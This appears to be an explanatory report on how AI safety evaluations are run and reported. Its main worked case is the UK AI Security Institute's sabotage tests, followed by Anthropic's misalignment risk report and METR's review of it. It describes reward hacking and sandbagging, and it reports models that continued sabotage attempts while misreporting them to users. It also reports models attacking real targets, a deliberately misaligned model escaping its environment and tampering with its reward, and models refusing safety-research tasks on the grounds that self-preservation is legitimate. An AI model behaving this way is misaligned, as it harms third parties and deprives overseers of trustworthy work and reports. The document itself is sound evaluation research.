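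A model's score can depend on its token budget. When the UK institute raised the token limit on a set of hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A report on such a test should describe its score as a lower bound. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. A model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts could still be dangerous, because at $5 an attempt an attacker would pay $250 on average for a success.

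OpenAI's six items omit conflicts of interest and the terms on which the developer granted access, which is awkward because OpenAI is advising the people who evaluate its own models. OpenAI also advises evaluators on elicitation and asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. Both should reduce the risk of underestimating a model, but readers should know which parts of a test the developer suggested.

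### Checks on the score

Evaluators can run a test exactly as described and still get a misleading number. OpenAI gives an example from METR, which estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

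OpenAI wants reports to describe how the evaluators looked for reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the score. Reward hacking makes a model look too capable, while the other three make it look less capable than it is, so they are the main worry when evaluators claim that a model can't do something.

The main statistical requirement in the Canadian paper is a confidence interval for almost every result. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, however. With 1,000 questions, the intervals for 83% and 87% would still overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference would be significant at the 5% level. Publishing the results for each question would allow an even more precise comparison, because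 both models answered the same questions.

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also describes, shows why reports should cover evaluation awareness. Apollo created situations in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100%, showing little sign of deliberate underperformance. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

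A model that suspects such a test has a reason to answer honestly whatever its tendencies, so the samples with signs of suspicion are weak evidence. The other 48% are better evidence, and nearly all of them must also have been correct because the overall score was almost perfect. However, the model may have had suspicions that its visible reasoning didn't show. The Network makes the same reservation and describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

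The Network requires evaluators to report awareness only where they observe it. A report that doesn't mention awareness is therefore as ambiguous as a trial report that doesn't mention harms, and the Network has no equivalent of CONSORT's item on zero events.

Apollo's test measures a propensity, namely whether a capable model chooses to do badly. But OpenAI says in a footnote that its playbook doesn't settle how outsiders should evaluate propensities or misalignment, because a scaffold that supports longer tasks may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

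### Who did the testing, and on whose terms

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for the relationship between evaluators and developers, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren, Foster et al.). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to 4 December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, groups its requirements under five aims: sufficient access, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods, and protection of sensitive information.

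SecureBio requests access to a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and to another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports state which version it used for each test. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so publicly and explains how this affects its judgement of the risk.

SecureBio sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, and it discloses whether it did. It refuses funding that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, and developers see a draft before publication.

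SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that its findings aren't taken out of context, and corrects errors publicly. But it does this only "where public disclosure is appropriate", so it can choose not to publish. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which covers unreleased models, including the timing of an evaluation and the developer's identity. METR has good reasons for this, but if such an evaluation never led to a report, outsiders might not know that it had taken place, a problem that clinical trial registries exist partly to prevent.

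Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on independence have serious loopholes. He imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation. The money comes from a charity run by their father, who is an investor in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the company they assess owns them, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

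Better rules could close most of these gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum has already gone further for *embedded* evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has more than 100 signatories and opposes using evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. The letter also calls for embedded evaluators to disclose the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. *Audit Cards* (2025), an earlier checklist, has similar questions about access, restrictions and conflicts of interest.

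Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may not be invited back, and disclosing that risk doesn't help much because everyone who depends on a developer's goodwill faces it. Legal requirements for outside testing, like those in the Code, reduce the pressure but don't remove it if the developer can still choose the evaluator.

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and less power than the companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a developer can undermine evaluators' independence or credibility by exerting too much control over their access, notes or records.

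### Three tiers of disclosure

Evaluators who want to be open still have to decide who should see which information. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, proposes three tiers of disclosure for tests of biological risk: the public, trusted networks such as government agencies and selected researchers, and private disclosure to those responsible for containing the risk. The proposal reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member firms and expert discussions.

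Five disclosures about an imaginary model would fall into the tiers as follows:

| Disclosure | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 22% on our private test of virology troubleshooting. Specialists scored 38%." | Public | It gives the main finding and a human comparison without hazardous detail |
| A sample question with the virus's name removed | Public | It shows what the test demands, provided that the rest of the question is harmless |
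| The prompts and tools that raised the score from 22% to 31% | Trusted networks | They help experts to interpret and repeat the test, but could also help attackers |
| The full attack that the evaluators had in mind, with the pathogen and each step | Trusted networks | Experts need it to judge whether the test is relevant; for the gravest threats it should stay mostly private |
| A prompt that reliably defeats the model's refusals | Private | The developer needs it to fix the flaw; wider sharing can follow the fix or a set period, such as 12 months |

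The third row is the most contentious. A reader who sees only the 22% can't tell how hard the evaluators tried, and the 31% shows that the effort mattered. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want elicitation methods to be public, but says there was no consensus. As a compromise, it suggests evaluators could publish the hours they spent or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. Hours are a poor substitute because 200 hours on an unsuitable scaffold may achieve less than 20 on a good one.

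The result can also change which tier a disclosure belongs in. If a model proves dangerous, evaluators may withhold most of the details and publish only the overall level of risk. If evaluators claim that a model *lacks* a capability, some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum want them to disclose more than usual, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and the model has apparently shown nothing dangerous. This argument is sound for scores and methods but weaker for the test questions, which can contain hazardous information however the model answers them.

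When secrecy is tied to results, and a developer publishes full details for four models but is vague about the fifth, readers will suspect that the fifth did something alarming. They could be right, or the developer could have become less open in general. An attestation of the kind STREAM describes could show which explanation is correct.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Evaluators have two good reasons to withhold details, and each applies to different information. Publication can help someone cause harm, and it can spoil the test by putting the questions into a future model's training data.

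For hazardous datasets, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators built and checked the questions, along with descriptive data and perhaps some invented examples. When publishing the questions could spoil a test, it recommends keeping some of them private as a control. If a model scores 75% on the published questions and 55% on equally hard private ones, it was probably trained on the published set. The private share has to be large, because a developer can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

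SecureBio applies this caution to developers as well. It doesn't give them the answers to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that they can't train for particular tasks. But the Canadian paper notes that developers may need detailed findings to fix a model. The two positions are compatible if evaluators describe a weakness without sharing the questions that exposed it.

Withholding a test set keeps it out of future models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the evaluators' mistakes. A question may have the wrong answer key, or the system prompt may mention a supervisor, as it does in most of Alder's scenarios. Readers would quickly discover either fault if they had the text.

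Neither reason justifies withholding everything. Disclosing the number of runs, the grader's error rate, the dates of access or the source of the evaluator's funding could neither help anyone make a pathogen nor teach a future model the answers. An evaluator that omits these details on grounds of safety should have to explain why disclosing them would be dangerous.

The balance between disclosure and secrecy is different for sabotage tests than for biological weapons tests. A scenario about deleting rows from a dataset gives an attacker little help. The main reason to keep it secret is that a model trained on published scenarios might recognise similar ones and behave well, which would spoil the test. Evaluators could publish a few examples and withhold the rest, or release scenarios once they stop using them. Either approach would leave some risk that models learn what such tests look like,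 but it would let readers criticise actual scenarios.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that publication alone can't provide enough assurance about the most advanced models. Many details are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them, and public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. They propose that auditors with secure access to private information verify companies' claims and state how much confidence the audit supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the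 company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. They require progressively fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell or conduct such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal. Publishing the level would still help readers see how far the auditors had relied on what the company told them.

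## A propensity evaluation as reported: the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Alexandra Souly and four colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a kind of test that most of this guidance leaves out. The study examines whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would secretly sabotage AI safety research. Undetected sabotage could leave the company's later models with weaker safeguards.

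The institute tested four models from late 2025: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 (the "preview"), and OpenAI's GPT-5. AISI's post *Investigating models for misalignment* (26 November 2025) described the results for the three Anthropic models, and the April 2026 report added GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but the report is still a useful example of how to report a clean result on a propensity and what such a report can omit.

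### A simulated research assistant

A second model, the *evaluator model*, simulates the laboratory in these tests by playing both the user and the computer. When the tested model tries to open a file, the evaluator model generates the contents. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri runs the exchange. The institute used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator model in every test, including those where Sonnet 4.5 was also the tested model.

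The standard version of Petri often produced unconvincing scenarios. The evaluator model would invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake output, or behave unlike a real user. The institute therefore built a new scaffold that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it might run inside Anthropic. The team intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and copied its tools and how it manages long conversations. The tested model receives a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools.

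Each scenario combines four factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Safety-relevant (such as making a model less inclined to protect itself, making it less quick to report people to the authorities, or changing its values) or general (such as improving its maths or fixing its tool-calling errors) |
| Research activity | For example, writing synthetic training data, summarising experiments, or choosing monitors for live traffic |
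| Replacement threat | The research is on the tested model itself, or on another model |
| Autonomy | The tested model works alone, or helps a user |

For example, a user might ask the tested model to write training data that will make a model of the same name less inclined to protect itself. The tested model could sabotage this by writing examples that teach nothing, or that reward the behaviour they are supposed to discourage. Every scenario contains opportunities for such sabotage, which would generally leave the other model less changed, or closer to the tested model's own values.

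Souly and colleagues based the safety-relevant motivations on their earlier interactions with Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of the preview. This is a sensible way to elicit a propensity, because it focuses the test on subjects where those models had behaved unusually. But the researchers don't describe similar work for GPT-5, so the scenarios may have been less likely to elicit sabotage from it.

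### What the ablations change

An *ablation* removes one part of a set-up to see what difference it makes. The main results cover five sets of scenarios:

| Set | Motivation | Replacement threat | Pressure to find misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety-relevant | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety-relevant | No | Yes |
| General Research | General | Yes | Yes |
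| General Research, No Pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | No | No |

The pressure comes from an instruction to the evaluator model, quoted in the appendix. The evaluator model's ultimate goal was to get the tested model to sabotage the task without the user noticing. To do so, it had to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests, but not so strongly that the tested model refused. Readers need this wording because it would have helped them judge how spontaneous any sabotage was, and because, since the tests found none, it shows that the evaluator model was trying to provoke some.

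The evaluator model sometimes took the instruction too far. For example, it turned a harmless task about improving a model's maths into one about training models to solve pupils' homework instead of offering teaching advice, and some models refused to do it. The "No Pressure" sets therefore leave out the instruction. They also replace the description of what a misaligned model would do with a note that the task is benign, so the comparison changes two things at once.

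The "No Threat" sets also have a weakness, because even if the research is on a different model, the tested model might expect that model to replace it.

The ablations can't show what makes sabotage more likely, because no sabotage was confirmed in any set. They provide information only about behaviour that did occur, mainly refusals and remarks about being tested.

### Three ways to count a run

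The evaluator model can roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach, and it often does so when the tested model refuses or mentions that it might be in a test. A single run can therefore have several *branches*, which makes percentages ambiguous. If the tested model mentions testing in only one of two branches, the run could count as one case of evaluation awareness, half a case, or none.

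The institute uses three measures, which can differ widely. Here are five imaginary runs:

| Run | Mention of testing in each branch, in order | Last branch | Any branch | Share of branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes, no | no | yes | 3/4 |
| 2 | yes, no | no | yes | 1/2 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| 5 | no, no | no | no | 0 |

Counting only the last branch gives 1 run in 5, or 20%. Counting a run if any branch contains a mention gives 3 in 5, or 60%. The average over branches takes the share within each run and then averages the runs:

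$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{2}+0+1+0\right) = 45\%.$$

Pooling all ten branches would give a fourth answer, 50%, because runs with more branches would then count for more.

For a claim that sabotage is absent, "any branch" is the right choice, since one real case should count even if the evaluator model later abandoned that branch. The institute used it for the sabotage flags. It used the last branch to compare its scaffold with standard Petri, because the question there was whether the evaluator model could find a branch in which the tested model didn't mention testing. (As the team points out, the evaluator model may simply have found a branch in which it failed to notice the mention.)

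The headline figures for evaluation awareness are averages over branches, and they probably understate how often a model would mention testing if the conversation were never rolled back. If a model mentioned testing in 30% of branches, and the evaluator model retried up to twice but only after a mention, the last-branch rate would be $0.3^3$, or about 3%, and the average over branches would be about 17%. Of these three measures, only "any branch" would give 30%. A figure for first branches alone would avoid the problem, but the institute doesn't give one.

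Extra branches also add less evidence than extra runs. Two branches of the same run share a scenario and usually an opening, so 100 runs with 300 branches are not the same as 300 independent tests.

### No confirmed sabotage, but many refusals

A model grader, which had notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, flagged a small fraction of runs. Human reviewers attributed the flags to grader error. In most of the flagged runs, the tested model had done something suboptimal but justified it reasonably. Souly and colleagues can't completely rule out that some were sabotage attempts, but their best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

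That is plausible, but a competent saboteur would also have a reasonable justification. The reviewers had the Anthropic models' reasoning, which should have helped them tell a mistake from a pretext. Readers have neither the reasoning nor the flagged trajectories, and even two or three examples would have let them judge for themselves.

Sonnet 4.5 and the preview often refused the safety-relevant tasks, while Opus 4.1 refused much less and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. In their refusals, Sonnet 4.5 and the preview sometimes objected to the aim of the research, for instance on the grounds that a model's self-preservation is legitimate in some circumstances. They also objected to helping train themselves and to changing live models without proper human approval.

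In the ablations, refusals depended mostly on the research motivation, and removing the replacement threat did not change the overall rate. Removing the pressure reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for the preview. Visible reasoning made the preview somewhat less likely to refuse, apparently because its reasoning sometimes went from a possible refusal to the conclusion that it was overthinking the task.

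Refusing openly isn't sabotage, but it weakens the evidence that a model doesn't sabotage, because a model that declines a task has no opportunity to spoil it secretly. If a model refused in 60 of 100 runs and never went on to attempt the task in those runs, only the other 40 would provide evidence that it doesn't sabotage. Rollback recovers some refused runs by giving the model another chance to comply. When models worked alone, the scaffold also sent them reminders to finish, and some started the task after two or three. The institute doesn't state how many runs included a real attempt at the work, which readers need to know to interpret the result.

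Models also refused to help with the team's own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format the text of the scenario descriptions, and it at first refused to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test. It agreed to edit the transcripts after a researcher added a file explaining why the research was important. The preview refused even with the file. These are only anecdotes, but they show that the refusals weren't purely a product of the simulation.

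### Stated and prompted awareness

Souly and colleagues used two measures of whether a model recognises a test, and these gave different impressions of the preview.

The first measure, *unprompted* or stated awareness, is how often a model brings up testing of its own accord. Another model searched the trajectories for such remarks, and people checked what it found. Averaged over branches and across all scenarios, the rates were:

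| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The summary calls the preview's improvement "slight", although its rates were less than half those of Sonnet 4.5. The figures include passing and hypothetical remarks, after which the model often carried on as if the work were real, so they overstate how often a model acted on an openly stated suspicion. They also omit any suspicion the model didn't express.

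The institute measured *prompted* awareness by asking the models directly. In a pairwise comparison, the model saw two trajectories in random order and had to choose the one more likely to come from an evaluation, so guessing would be right half the time. In post-hoc questioning, the team loaded one trajectory into the model's context, as if the model had just finished the task, and asked whether the task had been an evaluation.

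On this measure, the preview was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings, even though it mentioned testing less often. Reporting only how often the models mentioned testing would have made the preview's clean result look more convincing than it was. The second measure can overstate awareness, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about it while it worked.

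### Checking the simulation against real use

To test whether its scaffold was realistic, the institute logged its staff's use of Claude Code. A model summarised the task in each session, and the team ran those tasks through the scaffold. This produced real and simulated versions of the same kinds of work, so any difference a model detected should have come from the simulated environment, not the task.

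Most models did worse than chance at telling the two apart, and the best, the preview, was right 62% of the time. The scaffold also improved on standard Petri. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage trajectories from both, it picked the Petri version as more test-like 74% of the time.

The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use. Their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situations and high stakes. The institute had made the environment fairly convincing, but the tasks themselves revealed that it was a test, and the clean result comes from those tasks.

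The comparison has other limits. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself. The preview was therefore comparing its own work with another model's, and differences in style may have helped it reach 62%. The real sessions also came from a government institute, so they may not resemble work inside an AI company. The summary reports near-chance accuracy for "all models", but according to the chart notes, GPT-5 was not included.

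Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate the results, because a model should become just as suspicious if a company gave it the same sensitive tasks as real work. Its behaviour in the test would then still be a fair guide. This is reasonable for a model's first encounters with such work. It is less convincing if the model does the work every day, or has access to a real codebase with years of history, because it would then have good evidence that the job is real. A model that had behaved well only out of suspicion might then stop behaving well.

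### What a reviewer would ask for

The report discloses the evaluation's design, the grader's false alarms and the main limitations, but its numbers are harder to review. It doesn't state how many runs the institute did, so readers can't work out how low a rate of sabotage the clean result supports. It also gives no confidence intervals.

The run count affects the awareness figures too. Treating each run as a single yes or no, these are approximate 95% intervals for two differences in the table of awareness rates, in percentage points:

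| Difference | Estimate | With 100 runs per rate | With 1,000 runs per rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 minus the preview, without reasoning | 13.8 | 3 to 25 | 10 to 17 |
| The preview with reasoning minus without | 4.4 | −5 to 14 | 1 to 8 |

The gap between the two models would probably be real in either case. But with 100 runs, the effect of reasoning on the preview could easily be due to chance.

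It is also unclear how many flags the reviewers checked. The main text suggests they checked all of them, but a chart caption mentions only "a subset of flagged samples". If the grader flagged 40 runs and people read 15, one of the other 25 could be a real case. The report should have given both numbers, along with how many people read each trajectory and how often they agreed.

Souly and colleagues also don't report reading any unflagged trajectories for sabotage. They explain that they relied on human review because the grader was difficult to tune without confirmed cases, but the only review they describe is of flagged samples. Reviewing these samples can correct false alarms but can't find cases the grader missed. The imaginary developer Alder dealt with this by writing 20 sabotaged trajectories and reading 60 unflagged ones.

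*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI's July 2026 post on models that broke the rules of hacking exercises, does better than the sabotage report. It estimates how many cases the institute's monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified, and it describes its results as lower bounds. The institute had plenty of real cheating to test the monitor on, but for sabotage it would have had to write the examples itself.

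The evidence for the clean result is weakest for GPT-5. The institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also writes less when it calls tools. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that its 0% rate of stated awareness may mean only that any suspicions were in reasoning they couldn't see. They didn't test its prompted awareness either, so readers have almost no information on whether GPT-5 recognised the test. Without the reasoning, it is also harder to tell a deliberate error from an accidental one.

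GPT-5 rarely refused, which counts in its favour because it had more opportunities to sabotage the work. But the report describes only a simulated version of Anthropic, and doesn't explain what GPT-5 was supposed to believe about its identity or employer. In the later work on cheating, the institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access. This is better than reporting a zero that readers could misinterpret.

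The preview also differed slightly from the model that customers received. Anthropic's model report on Opus 4.5 states that the institute began testing on 13 November 2025 and took eight days. The released version refused somewhat less and mentioned testing somewhat more often. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour in its own tests, so it expected that the institute would have found no sabotage in the released version either. That is probably right, but it relies on the developer's tests rather than the institute's.

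### "Initial evidence against"

The institute concludes, with suitable caution, that its testing provides "initial evidence against" the preview having propensities that contribute to a risk of safety research sabotage. It doesn't claim that the preview is safe, or even that it would never sabotage research. The institute warns that a model might sabotage work only when it is very confident of escaping detection, or in response to an untested trigger. It also notes that it tested a limited set of scenarios and left out other dangers, such as a model poisoning data or steering a company's decisions.

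The conclusion about the preview is fair. The institute used an evaluator model to try to provoke sabotage, the scenarios covered subjects that had already produced unusual behaviour, and the institute could read the tested model's reasoning, so a strong and frequent tendency to sabotage would probably have shown up. The evidence against a rare tendency is much weaker, and readers can't tell how much weaker without the number of runs or the grader's error rate.

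The limitations section extends a similar conclusion, "some evidence", to all the models tested. For GPT-5, this slightly overstates the evidence unless readers take "some" to mean very little. A separate conclusion for each model would have been clearer, since the institute had such different access to them.

### The institute's later propensity tests

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (27 April 2026) describes an expanded version of the test with 297 scenarios. The institute used it on pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no spontaneous sabotage and attributed the grader's flags to errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the safety tasks, so nearly all of their runs should have given them a chance to sabotage the research. In this respect, their clean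 results are stronger than those from 2025. However, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

The institute added a *continuation* test, in which another model writes the beginning of a sabotage attempt and the tested model takes over as if the earlier steps were its own. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning and its account to the user disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

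These rates are consistent with finding no cases of a model starting sabotage, because few models will be given a half-finished act of sabotage in real work. The institute treats the rates as less direct evidence. But they show that a model with no recorded cases of starting sabotage may still continue it and hide it. An evaluator could also use the half-written attempts to measure how often a grader misses sabotage.

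*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is the best example among the institute's propensity studies of how to report run counts and uncertainty. The researchers studied what makes models take actions that their operators wouldn't approve of, such as deleting messages that propose to restrict the AI. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports more than 600,000 evaluations of 23 models in 11 environments, or roughly 2,400 for each model in each environment. The researchers switched 12 features of the situation on and off at random, so they could estimate the effect of each feature separately and report their confidence in it. Giving the model an explicit goal changed the odds of misbehaviour by a factor of about 1.5, as did implying that the humans' goals conflicted with its own.

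That method works only when the behaviour occurs often enough to measure, so it would have revealed little about the causes of sabotage in a test that found none. But the institute could still have reported its run counts and uncertainty in the same way.

A later test did find serious misbehaviour. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the attacker tries to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on.

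In July 2026, models attacked real targets during one of the institute's hacking evaluations. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

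They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model may make the same mistake when real people are involved, so a remark about being tested does little to excuse misbehaviour. Such a remark is still a reason to doubt good behaviour.

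## A company's claim of low misalignment risk and METR's review

A sabotage test that finds no problems covers only a limited set of scenarios, but a developer has to judge the overall danger from its models. Anthropic publishes this judgement in risk reports, which combine evidence about what its models can do, how they tend to behave and whether the company could stop them. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" as of July. METR reviewed that part of the report in October and agreed with the rating, but relied on only part of Anthropic's argument.

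### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

The report runs to 186 pages and covers three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios also reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, an increase that the new rating alone doesn't show.

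The argument has eight claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim, in short | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Propensity |
| 4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Propensity |
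| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 | Safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways that things could go wrong | Completeness |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Tampering |

Claim 2 is only that the models' known misalignment is unlikely to do much damage. Claim 6 is more hedged than claim 5, which makes sense because a model misaligned in everything it did would be harder to contain than one that misbehaved in a few situations.

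Claim 3 comes closest to a clear result. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Two of the arguments conclude that the misalignment at issue is "unlikely" and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely", yet Anthropic concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely".

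Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that a model is secretly misaligned (odds of 1 to 4), and each piece of evidence divides the odds by five. The first piece lowers the probability to about 5%, and the second to about 1%. But if a model that hides its aims well would look equally reassuring on both pieces, the second adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 5%.

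Some of Anthropic's arguments probably share this kind of weakness. Earlier models looked safe partly because they did well on alignment tests, so a model that recognises tests could undermine both the argument from experience and the argument from current results. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The argument from training is more independent because it concerns what Anthropic did to the model, not how the model behaved afterwards.

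Later in August, however, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described serious problems in training. In April the company had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It had also accidentally trained on models' visible reasoning in a fraction of runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, a problem that could also affect evaluations that rely on staff to overrule a grader.

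The same post describes an experiment that strengthens the evidence on propensities. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic then ran several of its public models through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved as badly.

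This comparison is useful because it shows that the simulations can expose at least one kind of misalignment. It is less informative about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because Anthropic had produced the misaligned model by rewarding it for cheating. The phrase "not to the same degree" also means that the public models may still have misbehaved to some extent.

### METR's verdict

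In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

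The agreement and the criticism are consistent. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low will give "low" as a best guess, but a 20% chance of being wrong is a lot when the possible harm is a catastrophe. The doubt about methods matters more, because if Anthropic would probably have arrived at "low" even with a more dangerous model, the rating is weak evidence, for the same reason that a clean result is weak evidence when $d$ is small.

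Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review, which they describe as "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could see more of Anthropic's account of its own tests than the public could, but they had to take that account largely on trust, so METR's agreement is not a second measurement of the risk.

### Why the ground matters

For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to try, it has to be able to succeed, and nobody must stop it in time. As a rough model,

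$$\text{risk} = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{able, if it tries}) \times P(\text{not stopped, if able}).$$

A low product can come from a small number in any of the three places. These two imaginary assessments reach the same figure:

| | Tries | Able | Not stopped | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low because of capability | 20% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Low because of propensity | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |

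Suppose each company trains a more capable model, with a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk in the first assessment rises to 5%, a hundredfold increase, while the risk in the second doesn't change. If instead someone discovers that the alignment tests were worthless and the chance of trying is really 10%, the risk in the second assessment rises to 5% and the first doesn't change. A reader who knows only that both companies rated the risk as low can't tell which of these changes would raise it.

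METR's judgement resembles the first row, so it could go out of date quickly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, on well-specified tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

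Capability evidence still has an advantage over propensity evidence, because evaluators can push a model hard without distorting what they want to measure. But capability results also depend partly on propensity, since a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on the tests. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its list of limitations, saying that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

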